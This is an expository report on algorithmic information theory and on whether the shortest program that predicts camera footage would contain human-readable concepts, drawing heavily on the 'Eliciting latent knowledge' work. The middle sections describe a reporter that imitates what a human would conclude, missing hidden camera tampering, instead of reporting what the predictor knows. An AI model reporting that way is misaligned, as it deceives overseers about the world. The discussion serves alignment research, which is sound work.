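# Whether the simplest program that explains observations uses human-like concepts

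## Description length, programs and the question

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded the field independently in the 1960s. Solomonoff proposed predicting future observations with programs that reproduce past ones, giving more weight to shorter programs. The theory defines the length of such a program exactly, but it does not address whether a person who read the program would recognise anything in it, which is the subject of this report.

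Suppose a fixed camera in a park records one frame a second for several years, and somebody finds the shortest program that predicts each frame from the frames before it. An oak in the picture sways in the wind, casts a shadow that moves with the sun, hides people who walk behind it and drops its leaves in autumn. The program might have a variable for the oak and use it to work out the shadow, the hidden walkers and the leaves. It might instead track millions of small pieces of matter without distinguishing the wood from the air around it. Or it might use quantities nobody has named that combine to give the right pixels. The question is which of these to expect, for trees and for other things people have words for, such as diamonds and temperature.

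Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have two practical reasons to ask this question. First, if a system's model of the world were code whose parts they understood, they could check whether it predicts that the oak will fall, without relying on the system's answers. Second, an instruction to protect the oak has to refer to the part of the model that represents the oak. If the goal were defined on pixels instead, a photograph of an oak taped over the lens would satisfy it just as well. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) addresses the related problem of getting a predictor of camera footage to report facts that the footage hides.

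### The shortest program

Fix a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program, and write programs as strings of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x },

the length of the shortest program p that makes U print x and stop. (A different machine changes every K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x.)

In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line loop can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program for it is much shorter than the sequence itself. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern, and its shortest program is between those two in length. The binary digits of π look like coin tosses but can be printed by a short program. Grünwald and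 Vitányi (2008) point out in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that a program of fixed size can print the first n digits once it has the number n, which takes only about log n bits to state.

Conditional complexity measures what remains to be described once something else is known:

K(x|y) = min { length(p) : U(p, y) = x }.

Here the machine receives y as input, and y doesn't count toward the program's length. If x repeats a long, complicated block y a hundred times, K(x) is roughly K(y), while K(x|y) is tiny because the program only has to copy y. Similarly, a frame from the park camera takes a long program to produce from nothing, but a much shorter one given the previous frame.

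Few strings can be compressed by much. There are 2^n strings of n bits and fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, so fewer than one string in 2^k has a program that saves more than k bits. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) states that fewer than half of all strings up to a given length have a description that saves even one bit. Grünwald notes that a sequence of fair coin tosses can be compressed by more than 20 bits less than one time in a million. A large saving is therefore strong evidence that the data have structure, provided one chose the language before seeing the data.

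### A model plus the data it leaves over

If a coin is tossed 1,000 times and comes up heads 900 times, recording the sequence with one bit per toss takes 1,000 bits. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) describes a shorter record, which gives the number of heads and then the sequence's position in an ordered list of all sequences with that many heads. The number of heads has 1,001 possible values, so it takes about 10 bits. The list has about 6.4 × 10^139 entries, so the position takes about 464 bits. The total is about 474 bits, plus a short routine that rebuilds the sequence and is nearly the same length for a million tosses as for a thousand.

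That total is an upper bound on K(x), and some sequences have a K(x) far below it, such as 900 heads followed by 100 tails, which can be described in a few words. But the counting argument also applies within the list, and nearly every sequence in it needs about 464 bits even when the count is given.

A forecaster arrives at almost the same figure. Every probability distribution P corresponds to a code that uses −log₂ P(x) bits for the outcome x. Grünwald calls this the most important observation of his tutorial. A forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.9 on every toss needs about 0.15 bits for each head and 3.3 bits for each tail, or 469 bits for 900 heads and 100 tails, plus the bits needed to state the 0.9. Predicting data better is equivalent to encoding it in fewer bits, so programs that reproduce data and programs that predict it can be discussed almost interchangeably.

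The count and the position together form a two-part code, a description made of a model followed by the data encoded with the model's help. Its length is

L(H) + L(D|H),

where H is the hypothesis, or model, and D the data. The minimum description length principle (MDL), which the statistician Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, picks the H with the smallest total. In the idealised version that Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, analyse, both lengths are Kolmogorov complexities, and the quantity to minimise is K(H) + K(D|H).

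For the coin, the model "any sequence of 1,000 tosses" takes almost no bits to describe, but identifying the actual sequence then takes 1,000 bits. "Exactly 900 heads" takes 10 bits, and identifying the sequence takes another 464. "Exactly this sequence" takes about 474 bits and leaves nothing more to specify, so its total is about the same as that of "exactly 900 heads". Vitányi and Li break such ties in favour of the least complex H, which here is "exactly 900 heads". Of the 474 bits, then, about 10 concern the coin and 464 record the order in which heads and tails happened to fall.

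Grünwald gives a similar example from physics. A table lists the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. One can compress the table by stating the coefficients of a second-degree polynomial, the heights, and the small errors in the predicted times. The main coefficient depends on the acceleration due to gravity, which physicists had named long before anyone used it to compress a table. This is some evidence that short descriptions match human concepts, but it is weak because a person chose to describe the data with polynomials.

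### Keeping every program

Solomonoff did not pick a winner. He kept every program that fits the observations and weighted it by its length, so that a program of n bits gets weight 2^(−n). Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, write the resulting probability of observing x as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out any that merely add padding to a shorter one. This is the chance that the machine would print x if one fed it random bits. To predict the next bit, one compares M for the two ways in which x could continue. Since a program that is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much, simple explanations dominate without any explanation being ruled out. The programs must carry their own end markers, however. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*,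 shows that without this condition the sum can be infinite, because a single program followed by every possible string of ignored bits would enter it without end.

According to Rathmanner and Hutter, the shortest program contributes so much of the sum that M(x) is approximately 2^(−K(x)). The mixture and the shortest program can still make different predictions. Vitányi and Li consider a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, where the evidence so far favours 1/3 by two to one. The best single hypothesis gives the next toss a 1/3 chance of heads, while the weighted average gives 4/9, which matches neither hypothesis. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, note that an average over coins of every bias is not itself a coin with some bias. For the 1,000 tosses, weighting all biases equally gives a code length of 474 bits, the same as the two-part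 code, without settling on a bias or stating a count.

A mixture has no single ontology, meaning one set of variables and objects with which it represents the world, so it makes little sense to ask whether the mixture as a whole contains a tree. The question has to be about one hypothesis in it, and the natural choice is the hypothesis with the most weight after the data are observed. Vitányi and Li prove that this is essentially the hypothesis that ideal MDL selects, provided that the data look like a typical sample from it. The shortest program that outputs the data exactly must also reproduce the noise, and for the park camera, sensor noise could take up the great majority of the program. The model part of a two-part code is a better place to look for a tree, because the noise is encoded separately.

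### Why nobody can compute it

No program can compute K(x) for every x. Bédard's proof uses a version of Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase that itself has fewer than twenty. If a program for K existed, one could write another that goes through all strings in order, computes K for each, and prints the first string whose complexity exceeds some bound B. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number B, which takes about 2 log B bits. For a large enough B, the whole program is shorter than B bits, which contradicts the fact that the string it prints has complexity greater than B.

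One can still approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and recording the shortest that has printed x so far. The recorded program is eventually the shortest one, but in general nobody can tell when that has happened, because a shorter program may still be running. The Solomonoff mixture M(x) can be approximated from below by adding up the weights of programs as they produce x, but one can't tell how far the sum still is from M(x). Ideal MDL is defined using K, so it is no easier to compute.

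In practice, people use restricted versions of the ideal search. Some choose a narrower description language in which they can compute description lengths, such as polynomials or Markov chains (models in which the next symbol depends only on the last few), and accept that they will miss some regularities. Others run an ordinary compressor such as gzip and use the size of the compressed file in place of K. Claims about the true shortest program for a large body of observations therefore rest on argument or on extrapolation from these much narrower searches.

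### Three claims in one

The hope that the simplest program would be readable combines three claims: that the program is short, that it has separable parts, and that those parts match human concepts. Any one of these can be false even if the other two are true.

The length of the shortest program depends on how much structure the data have and how many bits it takes to describe that structure. A model of the park could be far smaller than the recording and still take billions of bits if it has to list where every branch was on the first morning. Every line of such a program might be intelligible, but the program might still be too long for anyone to read.

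Short length does not guarantee that a description has separable parts, meaning pieces that one can examine or change while leaving the rest alone. Vitányi and Li observe that a shortest description is itself random, so its text has no repetitions or spare labels to show where one piece ends and another begins. In the coin example, the description could drop the count and state only a position in a list of all 2^1000 sequences, ordered from fewest tails to most. For a sequence with 900 heads, that position takes at most 465 bits, plus about 10 to mark where the number ends. The total length barely changes, but the count no longer appears in the description as a separate item. A decoder that works through the list block by block will still recover the count, so it may appear while the program runs. A search for parts therefore has to cover the values a program computes as well as its text.

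A compact program with cleanly separated parts may still be divided in an unfamiliar way. Vitányi and Li remark that the relevant information in a painting could be the image, the brush strokes or some finer detail, depending on what interests the viewer. The park program might have one variable for each patch of moving texture, with the oak spread over forty of them and a few of those shared with the hedge behind it.

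## What it means for a program to use a human concept

Suppose the camera films a room where people come and go instead of the park, and somebody finds the shortest program that predicts its frames. Whether that program uses the concept "how many people are in the room" depends on how close a match we require. From strictest to loosest, we could require that the program have a named part for the number, that it compute the number as it runs, that a short rule give the number from the program's state, or that there be some way to get the number, even if that takes more work.

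### From a named part to a short translation

The strictest standard requires the program's text to have a separate piece for the number of people. This might be a list with one entry per person, which other pieces use to compute shadows and reflections. A reader could change the list without changing the rest of the program. The shortest program wouldn't include labels, so the reader would have to name the piece after checking what it tracks. That check could mislead, because a list of warm bodies matches the number of people until a dog enters. Christiano and colleagues describe a related danger, in which a search for better predictions keeps a familiar variable but changes its meaning. They consider this at least as bad as losing the variable, and worse if nobody notices.

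A program with no such piece could still compute the number of people as a step in producing each frame, and the next standard requires only that intermediate value. The program must also use the value as the number of people, because it computes many numbers and one of them may match only because it counts occupied chairs. Christiano and colleagues say that one sign a model knows a fact is a feature of its computation that reliably tracks the fact and improves its predictions by doing so. An experimenter could test for this by changing the value from 3 to 2 mid-run. If the program uses the value as the number of people, the next frames should show two people and two shadows.

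In a neural network, the state at each layer is a long list of numbers, and a concept need not correspond to a single number. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, say that a network acquires concepts when it forms "features", which are directions in the space of its internal states. Multiplying each number in the list by a fixed weight and adding the results gives the value of a feature. Even this weighted sum is a small translation, meaning a function that computes the value of a human concept from a program's internal state.

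Researchers disagree about how complicated such a function may be. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that neuroscientists commonly use weighted sums to relate brain activity to computational models, and that some critics find these maps too permissive while others find them too restrictive. Small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols can store them in a layered "onion" form that is not linear. The same paper reports no known case of a variable with a causal role having a non-linear form in a pretrained large language model.

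The third standard allows any function, provided that it is short. If s is the program's state and c the number of people, the obvious definition is that K(c|s) is small. For a single moment this is useless, since the number 3 takes only a few bits to print with or without the state. The definition needs a long record:

K(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ | s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) is much smaller than K(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ).

If the numbers vary enough over a year to need a long description, this is true only if a short rule can compute most of them from the states.

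In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a program has a variable for each point in space that records what is there, while a person thinks of a diamond as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". A rule for translating the program's variables into the person's terms searches the points until it finds the diamond, then checks which of the person's options covers that position. A rule for counting people is longer because it has to join neighbouring points into bodies and separate two people who are shaking hands. If the variables record only kinds of atoms, the rule must also specify which arrangements of atoms make a body.

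A rule for counting people from the program's state is short only relative to some other rule, and a natural comparison is a rule that counts them from the frames alone. The program can draw the frames from its state, so counting from the state never takes many more bits than drawing the frames and counting from those. If it takes just as many, the state doesn't help, and the translation from state to count contains everything needed to recognise people.

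### When any translation will do

The loosest standard requires only that one can compute the number of people from the program's state, however long or slow the computation. A compressed video file meets this standard, because one can decompress it and run software that recognises people. An encrypted copy of the video also meets it, because one can try every key. In general, a program meets the standard if situations with different numbers of people leave it in different states, because a table can then list the right number for each state. The standard allows this even if the table has more entries than the room has atoms. A program fails only if it has lost the information, for example because two people are behind a pillar and never affect a frame of the video.

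Experiments that change the state do not fix this standard. In causal abstraction, researchers map a network's internal states to the variables of an algorithm, then alter the states and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that with no limit on the map, any algorithm matches any deep network perfectly under mild conditions, one of which is that different inputs produce different states in every layer. The paper's experiments on two tasks gave nearly perfect matches even for networks with random weights. One task is to decide, given two pairs of items, whether the items are equal in both pairs or in neither. The other is to supply the missing name in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A network with random weights has learned nothing about either task, so the match must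 have come from the map.

Logic provides a more general version of the objection. Suppose we want the sentences "there are three people in the room", "one of them is by the door" and "nobody is under the table" to be true of a program's state. We can interpret variables 38, 187 and 502 as the people in the room, apply "by the door" only to variable 38, and apply "under the table" to nothing. All three sentences are then true, whatever those variables do in the program. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of objects and their properties, is true under some interpretation. If the state has enough parts, we can build the interpretation out of them. We therefore learn nothing about the program from the fact that some interpretation makes people's statements true.

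Requiring the interpretation to work on new cases as well would not rule out a translation containing a procedure that works out what a person would say in each new case and then assigns the variables so that the statement is true. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* likens its theorem to overfitting, but its maps also worked on test data that had not been used to fit them. The paper suggests weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, unless one has good reason to expect linear features.

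A translation's complexity matters because a 10,000-bit translation could simply contain the answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions. There are fewer than 2^201 translations of at most 200 bits, so if the answers came from coin tosses, the chance that any of these translations got every answer right would be below 2^(−9799). A 200-bit translation that succeeds therefore reflects a real relation between the states and the answers. But that relation might still depend on the frames. If the answers came from people who watched the video, a translation can succeed by reconstructing the video and imitating those people.

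### The direct translator and the human simulator

That possibility is the central difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault that protects a diamond. A predictor takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions by the vault's machinery, and predicts the footage that will follow. A reporter then reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. People supply the reporter's training answers, but only for scenes they are sure about. To make the problem definite, the report treats both the predictor and the human as Bayes nets, which are networks of variables where each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it.

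Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. A direct translator is a reporter that computes the value of the human's variable from the predictor's variables. A human simulator is a reporter that computes what a person would conclude from only the actions and the footage, including the predicted part. In ordinary scenes the two give the same answer. But suppose a robber puts a screen showing an empty room in front of the camera, and nothing in the footage ever reveals the screen. If the predictor forecasts an empty picture because of the screen, its variables must represent the tampering in some way. The direct translator then answers "one" and the human simulator answers "none". Training on scenes that people understand does not distinguish the two reporters. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator fits those answers better because it makes the same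 mistakes.

Only a direct translator would show that the predictor uses the concept, since a human simulator works equally well with any predictor that produces the same footage. Better prediction would not show this either. *ELK Thought Dump* points out that if one judges a predictor only by its observations, the obvious meaning of "true" is "predicts observations correctly", which excludes truths about people or objects outside the predictor.

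Christiano and colleagues concede that they cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. Intuitively, they think that the predictor's variables and the human's variables both correspond to reality, and that a translator combines the two correspondences.

### Which reporter is shorter

If both reporters fit the training answers, one might choose the shorter, which at first sight should be the direct translator. The translator only has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms. The human simulator has to contain the person's whole model of the world and a method of inference, because people judge a scene using what they know about doors, mirrors and shadows. Christiano and colleagues note that the translator's advantage grows if one trains a separate reporter for a single question, since the translator then needs only a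 few definitions while the simulator still needs nearly everything.

Their counterexample makes the predictor's model larger or more remote from the human's. If the predictor works with rigid bodies, the translator needs a rule for which bodies are people. If it works with molecules, the translator also needs a rule for which molecules make up a body. A predictor that works with atoms adds a rule for grouping them into molecules, and one that works with fields adds a rule for finding the atoms. The length of the translator is then roughly

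T = T(people from bodies) + T(bodies from molecules) + T(molecules from atoms) + T(atoms from fields),

while the length of the human simulator, H, stays the same because it depends on the human's model. Once T exceeds H, a preference for short reporters selects the simulator, even for this one question.

The authors call the example unrealistic and say the layers could not continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. They think other mismatches could lengthen the translator in the same way. The argument shows that T could exceed H, but not that it does for people or diamonds in the actual world. A translator for many concepts would need to include the rules about atoms and molecules only once, so its length per concept would fall.

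A preference for fast reporters gives the direct translator a better chance. The simulator has to do inference in the human's model for every question, whereas the translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done. But if the predictor has 10^13 variables, looking at the relevant ones might take longer than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues regard this counterexample as less conclusive than the one about length, because it works only if inference in the human's model is fairly easy.

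### A short program with a long translation

Adding layers need not make the predictor longer too, as Christiano and colleagues show using Conway's Game of Life. The game is played out on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. In their example, the grid is the whole world, and people in it see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells.

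The predictor uses the rules of the grid. It goes through possible histories, discards those that conflict with the counts so far, and predicts from the rest. The people's model is made of objects. One kind has five cells and moves diagonally, and another has thirteen and moves along a row or column. The model also includes "active" regions, which grow and shrink at random, emit a five-cell object on 2% of steps, and become "stable" on 10%.

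To find a five-cell object in the predictor's state, the direct translator needs the pattern of cells people mean. The pattern fits in a 3-by-3 square, so 9 bits can encode it. An object that fills a 1,000-by-1,000 square could need a million bits, although a person's rule for how it moves might be no longer than the rule for the five-cell object. Christiano and colleagues assume that the translator grows in proportion to the number of cells in the objects, while the human's rules grow more slowly. If so, the translator would be longer than the simulator for large enough objects, even though the predictor's laws still take three lines.

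*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* gives an earlier version of the example that also includes the equivalent of a tampered camera. People divide the grid into "still life", which does not change, and "soup", which changes almost at random. Someone then builds a soup whose number of live cells stays constant. People who see only the counts would call it still life. A human simulator would also output "still life", but the intended translation would output "soup".

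The same article considers testing a translation by checking whether translating the current state and then applying the human's rules gives the same result as running the grid and then translating. A translation that maps every state to an empty grid passes, because an empty grid stays empty. In the room example, the equivalent translation would map every state to "nobody is there". The check is therefore useful only in combination with others, such as whether the translation gives correct answers in known cases.

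A different objection to the claim about length is that it assumes the translator lists each pattern cell by cell. The translator could instead define a pattern by its behaviour, for instance as the smallest one that moves in a given way. That might take only a line of code, plus an enormous search to find the pattern. For a predictor that works with quarks, Christiano and colleagues similarly suggest specifying that diamond is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the Earth's mantle, then searching for a function of the quarks that fits. A few facts may be enough to single out diamond, so the translator would not have to contain everything people know about it.

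If this works, K(concept | state) is at most about the length of a partial human description plus the code for the search, however many layers lie between the two models. But the human simulator also fits the facts about diamond, so the search needs a further condition to exclude it. The authors do not know whether a simple condition exists that would do this.

The three-line predictor also leaves out the starting state, which a predictor of a real room would need because the laws of physics alone do not predict a frame. A good predictor must give high probability to starting states that contain people. Christiano and colleagues doubt that it would help for the translator to reuse this information about people, since a human simulator accounts for the human part of the predictor equally well.

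They think the worst cases are those where the translation is more complex than the predictor. A reporter can then easily make up the structure people are looking for, even if the predictor lacks it. In the room example, a million-line translation of a thousand-line program would be poor evidence that the program counts people.

### Kinds of mismatch

Christiano and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model's ontology could differ from a person's. The most familiar is a difference in physics, as when people think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while the model contains only atoms and empty space. They find this example useful but do not think such a difference is very likely. If it did occur, they expect that people could use ordinary science to trace how the model's structures produce the familiar ones, and that the correct translation would be relatively easy to identify.

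A model could also use higher-level abstractions that people lack. The report describes hypothetical long-term predictions based on unfamiliar principles of sociology that never mention what any individual wants or believes. One could still derive predictions about individuals from them. A model might predict the flow of the crowd in the room without representing anyone in it, and the number of people would then follow from the flow.

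The authors worry most about "messy" mismatches, which can't be neatly described as higher-level or lower-level. A program might mix rules about how to reason with facts about the world, or it might capture real regularities through a mass of correlations without any hierarchy. Their evidence in 2021 was that researchers could recognise some of the computations inside large language models but could not recognise many others. They also thought these models might mostly use human concepts that nobody had yet found in them.

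These judgements concern models trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. They may not carry over to the shortest program. A trained network has to run on real hardware, which rules out tracking every atom in a room. A search for the shortest program has no such limit, and low-level physics may be short to write down, so the mismatch that the report considers unlikely could be the main one for the shortest program. That program would contain a messy collection of rules only if no shorter description gave the same predictions.

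A human concept can also be mistaken. Christiano and colleagues consider people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the model contains viruses. They think the reporter should say that miasma was present if ten guests fall ill after a party, because something real produces the pattern that people call miasma. It should not say so if a poisoner chose the same ten victims from the guest list, because the pattern then has a different cause. They admit that the boundary is vague. A translation therefore has to follow whatever usually produces the evidence for a concept, even when people's theory of it is wrong.

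*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that concepts of perceptible things, such as trees, people and diamonds, are unlikely to become alien as systems improve, because there may be no better way to identify a person than by the features people already use. It expects more divergence in theoretical concepts and in those made for a special purpose, such as "pawn" in chess. Physicists have replaced their theoretical concepts many times, while the concept of a dog has hardly changed since ancient Greece. As the essay acknowledges, the argument about perceptible things applies only to a system that already picks out people. A program that predicts frames may never need to sort objects into people and everything else. Showing that it must would require a reason why any accurate model has to contain a variable for that distinction, which theorems about natural latents try to provide.

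## The argument that the best compression is built from recognisable parts

Compression alone might give a reason to expect human-like concepts. A program that draws thousands of people can save many bits by describing a person once and then recording only how each individual differs. If the same is true of trees, doors and shadows, a search for the shortest program would find those concepts without anyone specifying them.

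The fullest statement of this argument is Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025). Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, wants a model of the world that people could read as they read a large body of computer code, and proposes to get it by compressing a large and varied collection of data. The argument has four premises:

1. The world has regularities that recur at many levels, from molecules to cells to animals to economies.
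2. The shortest description of the world contains each shared fact only once.
3. These shared facts are the values of high-level variables.
4. Human concepts track the same variables.

The same evidence supports both the regularities and their match with human concepts. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, yet they understand bodies, economies and large programs. They do this by chunking, dividing a body into organs, organs into tissues and tissues into cells, and understanding each level through the one below. They can also reason from a higher level to a lower one. To predict how a company will fare, they can work out the state of the economy and then its effect on that company, without modelling every other company. Ruthenis infers that the world must be structured to allow this, with the low-level parts of a system nearly independent of one another once its high-level state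 is known.

### Writing each shared fact once

In the park, the sun's position affects every shadow in the frame. If there are 500 shadows and the sun's position takes 20 bits, a program that encodes each shadow separately uses 10,000 bits for the sun's position, while a program that stores it in one variable uses 20. Programmers avoid similar repetition by moving repeated code into a function, a rule they call "don't repeat yourself". Ruthenis argues that the shortest lossless description of the world would follow this rule at every level, so that no bit of information appears in more than one variable.

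*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, which Ruthenis published a day later, gives a procedure for finding these variables. For every group of low-level variables, the procedure defines a new variable that holds whatever information all members of the group share. Any of that information that a larger group also shares stays only in the larger group's variable. The procedure then deletes any empty variables. The result is a hierarchy, with information shared by nearly everything at the top and the details of individual items at the bottom.

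For a toy shop's stock list, the hierarchy would have a variable for products, one below it for toys, and two below that for toy cars and construction toys, with a LEGO car under both. But the variable for toys holds only what toys share beyond being products. Ruthenis compares it to a correction term, which may be meaningless unless one knows what it corrects. To recover the concept "toy", one must combine that variable with the ones above it. The procedure therefore yields components of human concepts, though the instructions for combining them are short.

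Psychology offers separate support for the idea that the best compression uses human-like concepts. *The Search for Simplicity* (Chater, 1999) proposes that the mind chooses the pattern that gives the shortest encoding of the available information. Someone who sees black and white squares alternate expects them to keep alternating, although infinitely many continuations fit what they have seen. As with MDL, the pattern "anything can happen" is not chosen just because it is short, since it does nothing to shorten the data. Chater argues that the principle fits findings on perception, similarity, learning, memory and reasoning.

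If minds look for short encodings, they might settle on the same variables as a search for the shortest program. But a person's encoding has to suit human eyes, a small working memory and one lifetime of experience. Chater also warns that code lengths in two general-purpose languages may differ by a very large constant. He cites work in which different coding languages gave closely correlated lengths, but this correlation does not show that the encodings have the same parts.

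### Why one program is never longer

To test whether compression favours parts, suppose we describe n oaks using a prototype P, which holds what oaks have in common, and a separate program that turns P into each oak I₁, …, Iₙ. The alternative is a single program that prints the prototype and all the oaks in any way it can. Up to small terms,

K(P, I₁, …, Iₙ) ≤ K(P) + K(I₁|P) + … + K(Iₙ|P).

This holds because a short piece of code can join the shortest program for P and the shortest program for each oak given P into a single program. The code runs the program for P, keeps its output and passes that output to each of the others. The combined program's length is the right-hand side plus the joining code and the bits needed to state n. The shortest single program can't be longer than this one, and it may be shorter because it can also use anything the oaks share that P leaves out.

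Using a prototype still takes far fewer bits than describing every oak from scratch. If the prototype P takes 50,000 bits and each of 1,000 oaks takes another 2,000 given P, the total is 2.05 million bits, against about 52 million for 1,000 separate descriptions. Ruthenis is right that repetition takes many bits, but one undivided program can avoid it too, and the inequality shows that such a program never needs more bits than one built from prototypes.

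If a search may choose its own prototypes and instances to minimise the total, it can use the whole park as both its only prototype and its only instance. The total is then K(park) + K(park|park), and the second term is only a few bits because the program copies its input. No other division can improve on this by more than a few bits, since every division has to reproduce the park. The search can therefore meet the requirement to use prototypes and instances without identifying any individual object, such as an oak.

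### When the lengths nearly tie

How much longer is the divided description? The complexity of a pair is roughly the complexity of one member plus that of the other given the first. It follows that, up to logarithmic terms, the divided description exceeds K(I₁, …, Iₙ) by

K(P|I₁, …, Iₙ) + [K(I₁|P) + … + K(Iₙ|P) − K(I₁, …, Iₙ|P)].

The term before the bracket is the part of the prototype that one could not work out from the oaks. The bracket is the information that the oaks still share once one knows the prototype. If both are close to zero, dividing the description costs almost nothing. (A natural latent has to meet two similar conditions.)

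Suppose 200 of the oaks grow on a slope and lean the same way, and the lean takes 30 bits to describe. The general oak prototype does not include the lean, so the divided description repeats it 200 times and wastes almost 6,000 bits. Adding an intermediate prototype for oaks on the slope, as Ruthenis's hierarchy would, saves most of those bits. A deep enough hierarchy can therefore come close to the shortest program, provided that one can always move shared information into its own variable.

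Building a description from recognisable parts sometimes makes it longer. Suppose two cameras photograph the same scene as 1,000 pixels, each equally likely to be black or white, and each camera gets 5% of the pixels wrong at random. A description that separates the scene from the cameras' errors needs 1,000 bits for the scene and about 573 for the errors, for a total of about 1,573. A shorter description has no variable for the scene. It gives the first photograph in 1,000 bits and then lists where the second differs from it. The photographs differ in about 9.5% of pixels, so the list takes about 453 bits and the total is about 1,453.

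The extra 120 bits in the tidy description specify details of the scene that the photographs leave uncertain. Ten photographs leave almost nothing uncertain, and the same calculation then gives less than one extra bit. Seeing the same oak many times therefore means that a variable for the oak adds almost nothing to the length of the description. But it does not make the variable necessary, and when programs with and without the variable are almost equal in length, a small detail of the programming language could determine which is shortest.

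Ties can also leave the choice of variables open. Ruthenis considers two independent random bits and a third variable that records whether they differ. Two bits are enough to describe the pair, but a description that includes the third variable uses three. Yet people have words for many joint properties like this, including the shape of a group of lit cells on a grid, which reveals almost nothing about any single cell. Ruthenis treats this as an unsolved problem and tentatively suggests that joint properties might count as part of the model instead of part of the data.

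One can recover two bits from a record of the first bit and whether the two differ. A record of both bits, or of the second bit and whether they differ, is just as long, so shortness gives no reason to prefer the description that contains the variable people have a word for.

A more basic difficulty is that the shortest description may not contain a shared fact even once. In a deterministic world with short laws, the laws and one starting state generate everything that follows. The similarities between oaks then need no extra bits, because they follow from the laws and the starting state, just as the digits of π follow from a short program. High-level variables could save bits only by shortening the description of the starting state, and the program would not need them after that. They are more likely to save bits when the data cover only a small part of the world, as camera frames do, because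 a rough model of an oak may be shorter than a starting state from which an oak would grow.

### Why a shortest program looks like noise

Vitányi and Li observe that a shortest description is itself random. To prove this, let p be the shortest program that prints x, and suppose that some much shorter program q prints p. Then the program "run q, then run whatever it prints" would print x and be shorter than p, which contradicts the choice of p. K(p) is therefore at least the length of p, minus a constant for the extra instruction.

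No instructions can be much more common than others in the shortest program, p, because giving the common ones shorter codes would then shorten p. Simple statistical tests therefore can't distinguish p from a series of coin tosses. The same is true of a compressed archive of well-organised Python code. Like the archive, p could contain packed text that is orderly once unpacked, along with a small unpacker, so its random appearance does not show that it lacks parts.

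Very short programs can be hard to read for other reasons. A superoptimiser tries every short sequence of machine instructions until it finds one that computes a given function. Henry Massalin, who built the first in 1987, applied it to the sign function, which gives −1 for negative numbers, 0 for zero and 1 for positive numbers. A programmer would normally use two comparisons, but the superoptimiser found a sequence of four instructions with no comparisons. The sequence uses two storage locations, A and B, and a carry flag, a single bit that records whether the last addition or subtraction carried or borrowed beyond the leftmost bit. A starts with the number and B can start with anything.

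1. Add A to itself. The flag becomes 1 if the number was negative and 0 otherwise.
2. Subtract B from itself, then subtract the flag. B becomes −1 if the number was negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Subtract A from zero, then subtract the flag. The flag becomes 0 if the number was zero and 1 otherwise.
4. Add B to itself, then add the flag. B now holds the sign.

The third instruction matters only for its effect on the flag, because the program never uses the value left in A. The flag means "negative" after the first instruction and "not zero" after the third. The program computes both of these human concepts but keeps each only briefly, in a bit that soon means something else.

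Code golf, in which people compete to write the shortest source code for a task, usually produces programs with more parts that a reader can recognise. One popular task is to print the numbers from 1 to 100, but with "Fizz" in place of multiples of 3, "Buzz" in place of multiples of 5, and "FizzBuzz" in place of multiples of both. A common short solution in Python tests whether the remainder after dividing the number by 3 is less than 1, then multiplies the word "Fizz" by the result. Python treats true as 1 and false as 0, so the word appears once or not at all. The rules for 3 and 5 are still separate pieces of the code, although a reader has to work out what the multiplication does.

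These programs are tiny, and a trick that matters a lot in four instructions would matter little in a program of a billion bits. But finding the shortest program means making every saving, however small, and a large program has more places to make them. Some savings would also produce parts that don't match human concepts. If the code for fluttering leaves and the code for ripples on a pond shared most of their steps, the shortest program could use one routine for both, with a switch for the differences. It would contain the shared steps only once, as Ruthenis expects, but those steps would describe a category that includes both leaves and ripples, which people have no word for.

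### A computer inside the simulation

One might try to keep a model readable by fixing the meaning of its variables in advance. Suppose somebody writes a quantum chemistry simulator, which computes how an arrangement of atoms changes. They then search only for a starting arrangement and a rule that turns the simulator's state at each moment into a camera frame. The simulator receives no observations as it runs, so the starting arrangement and the rule have to account for every frame. They hope to then find the diamonds in the model by looking for carbon atoms in the right lattice.

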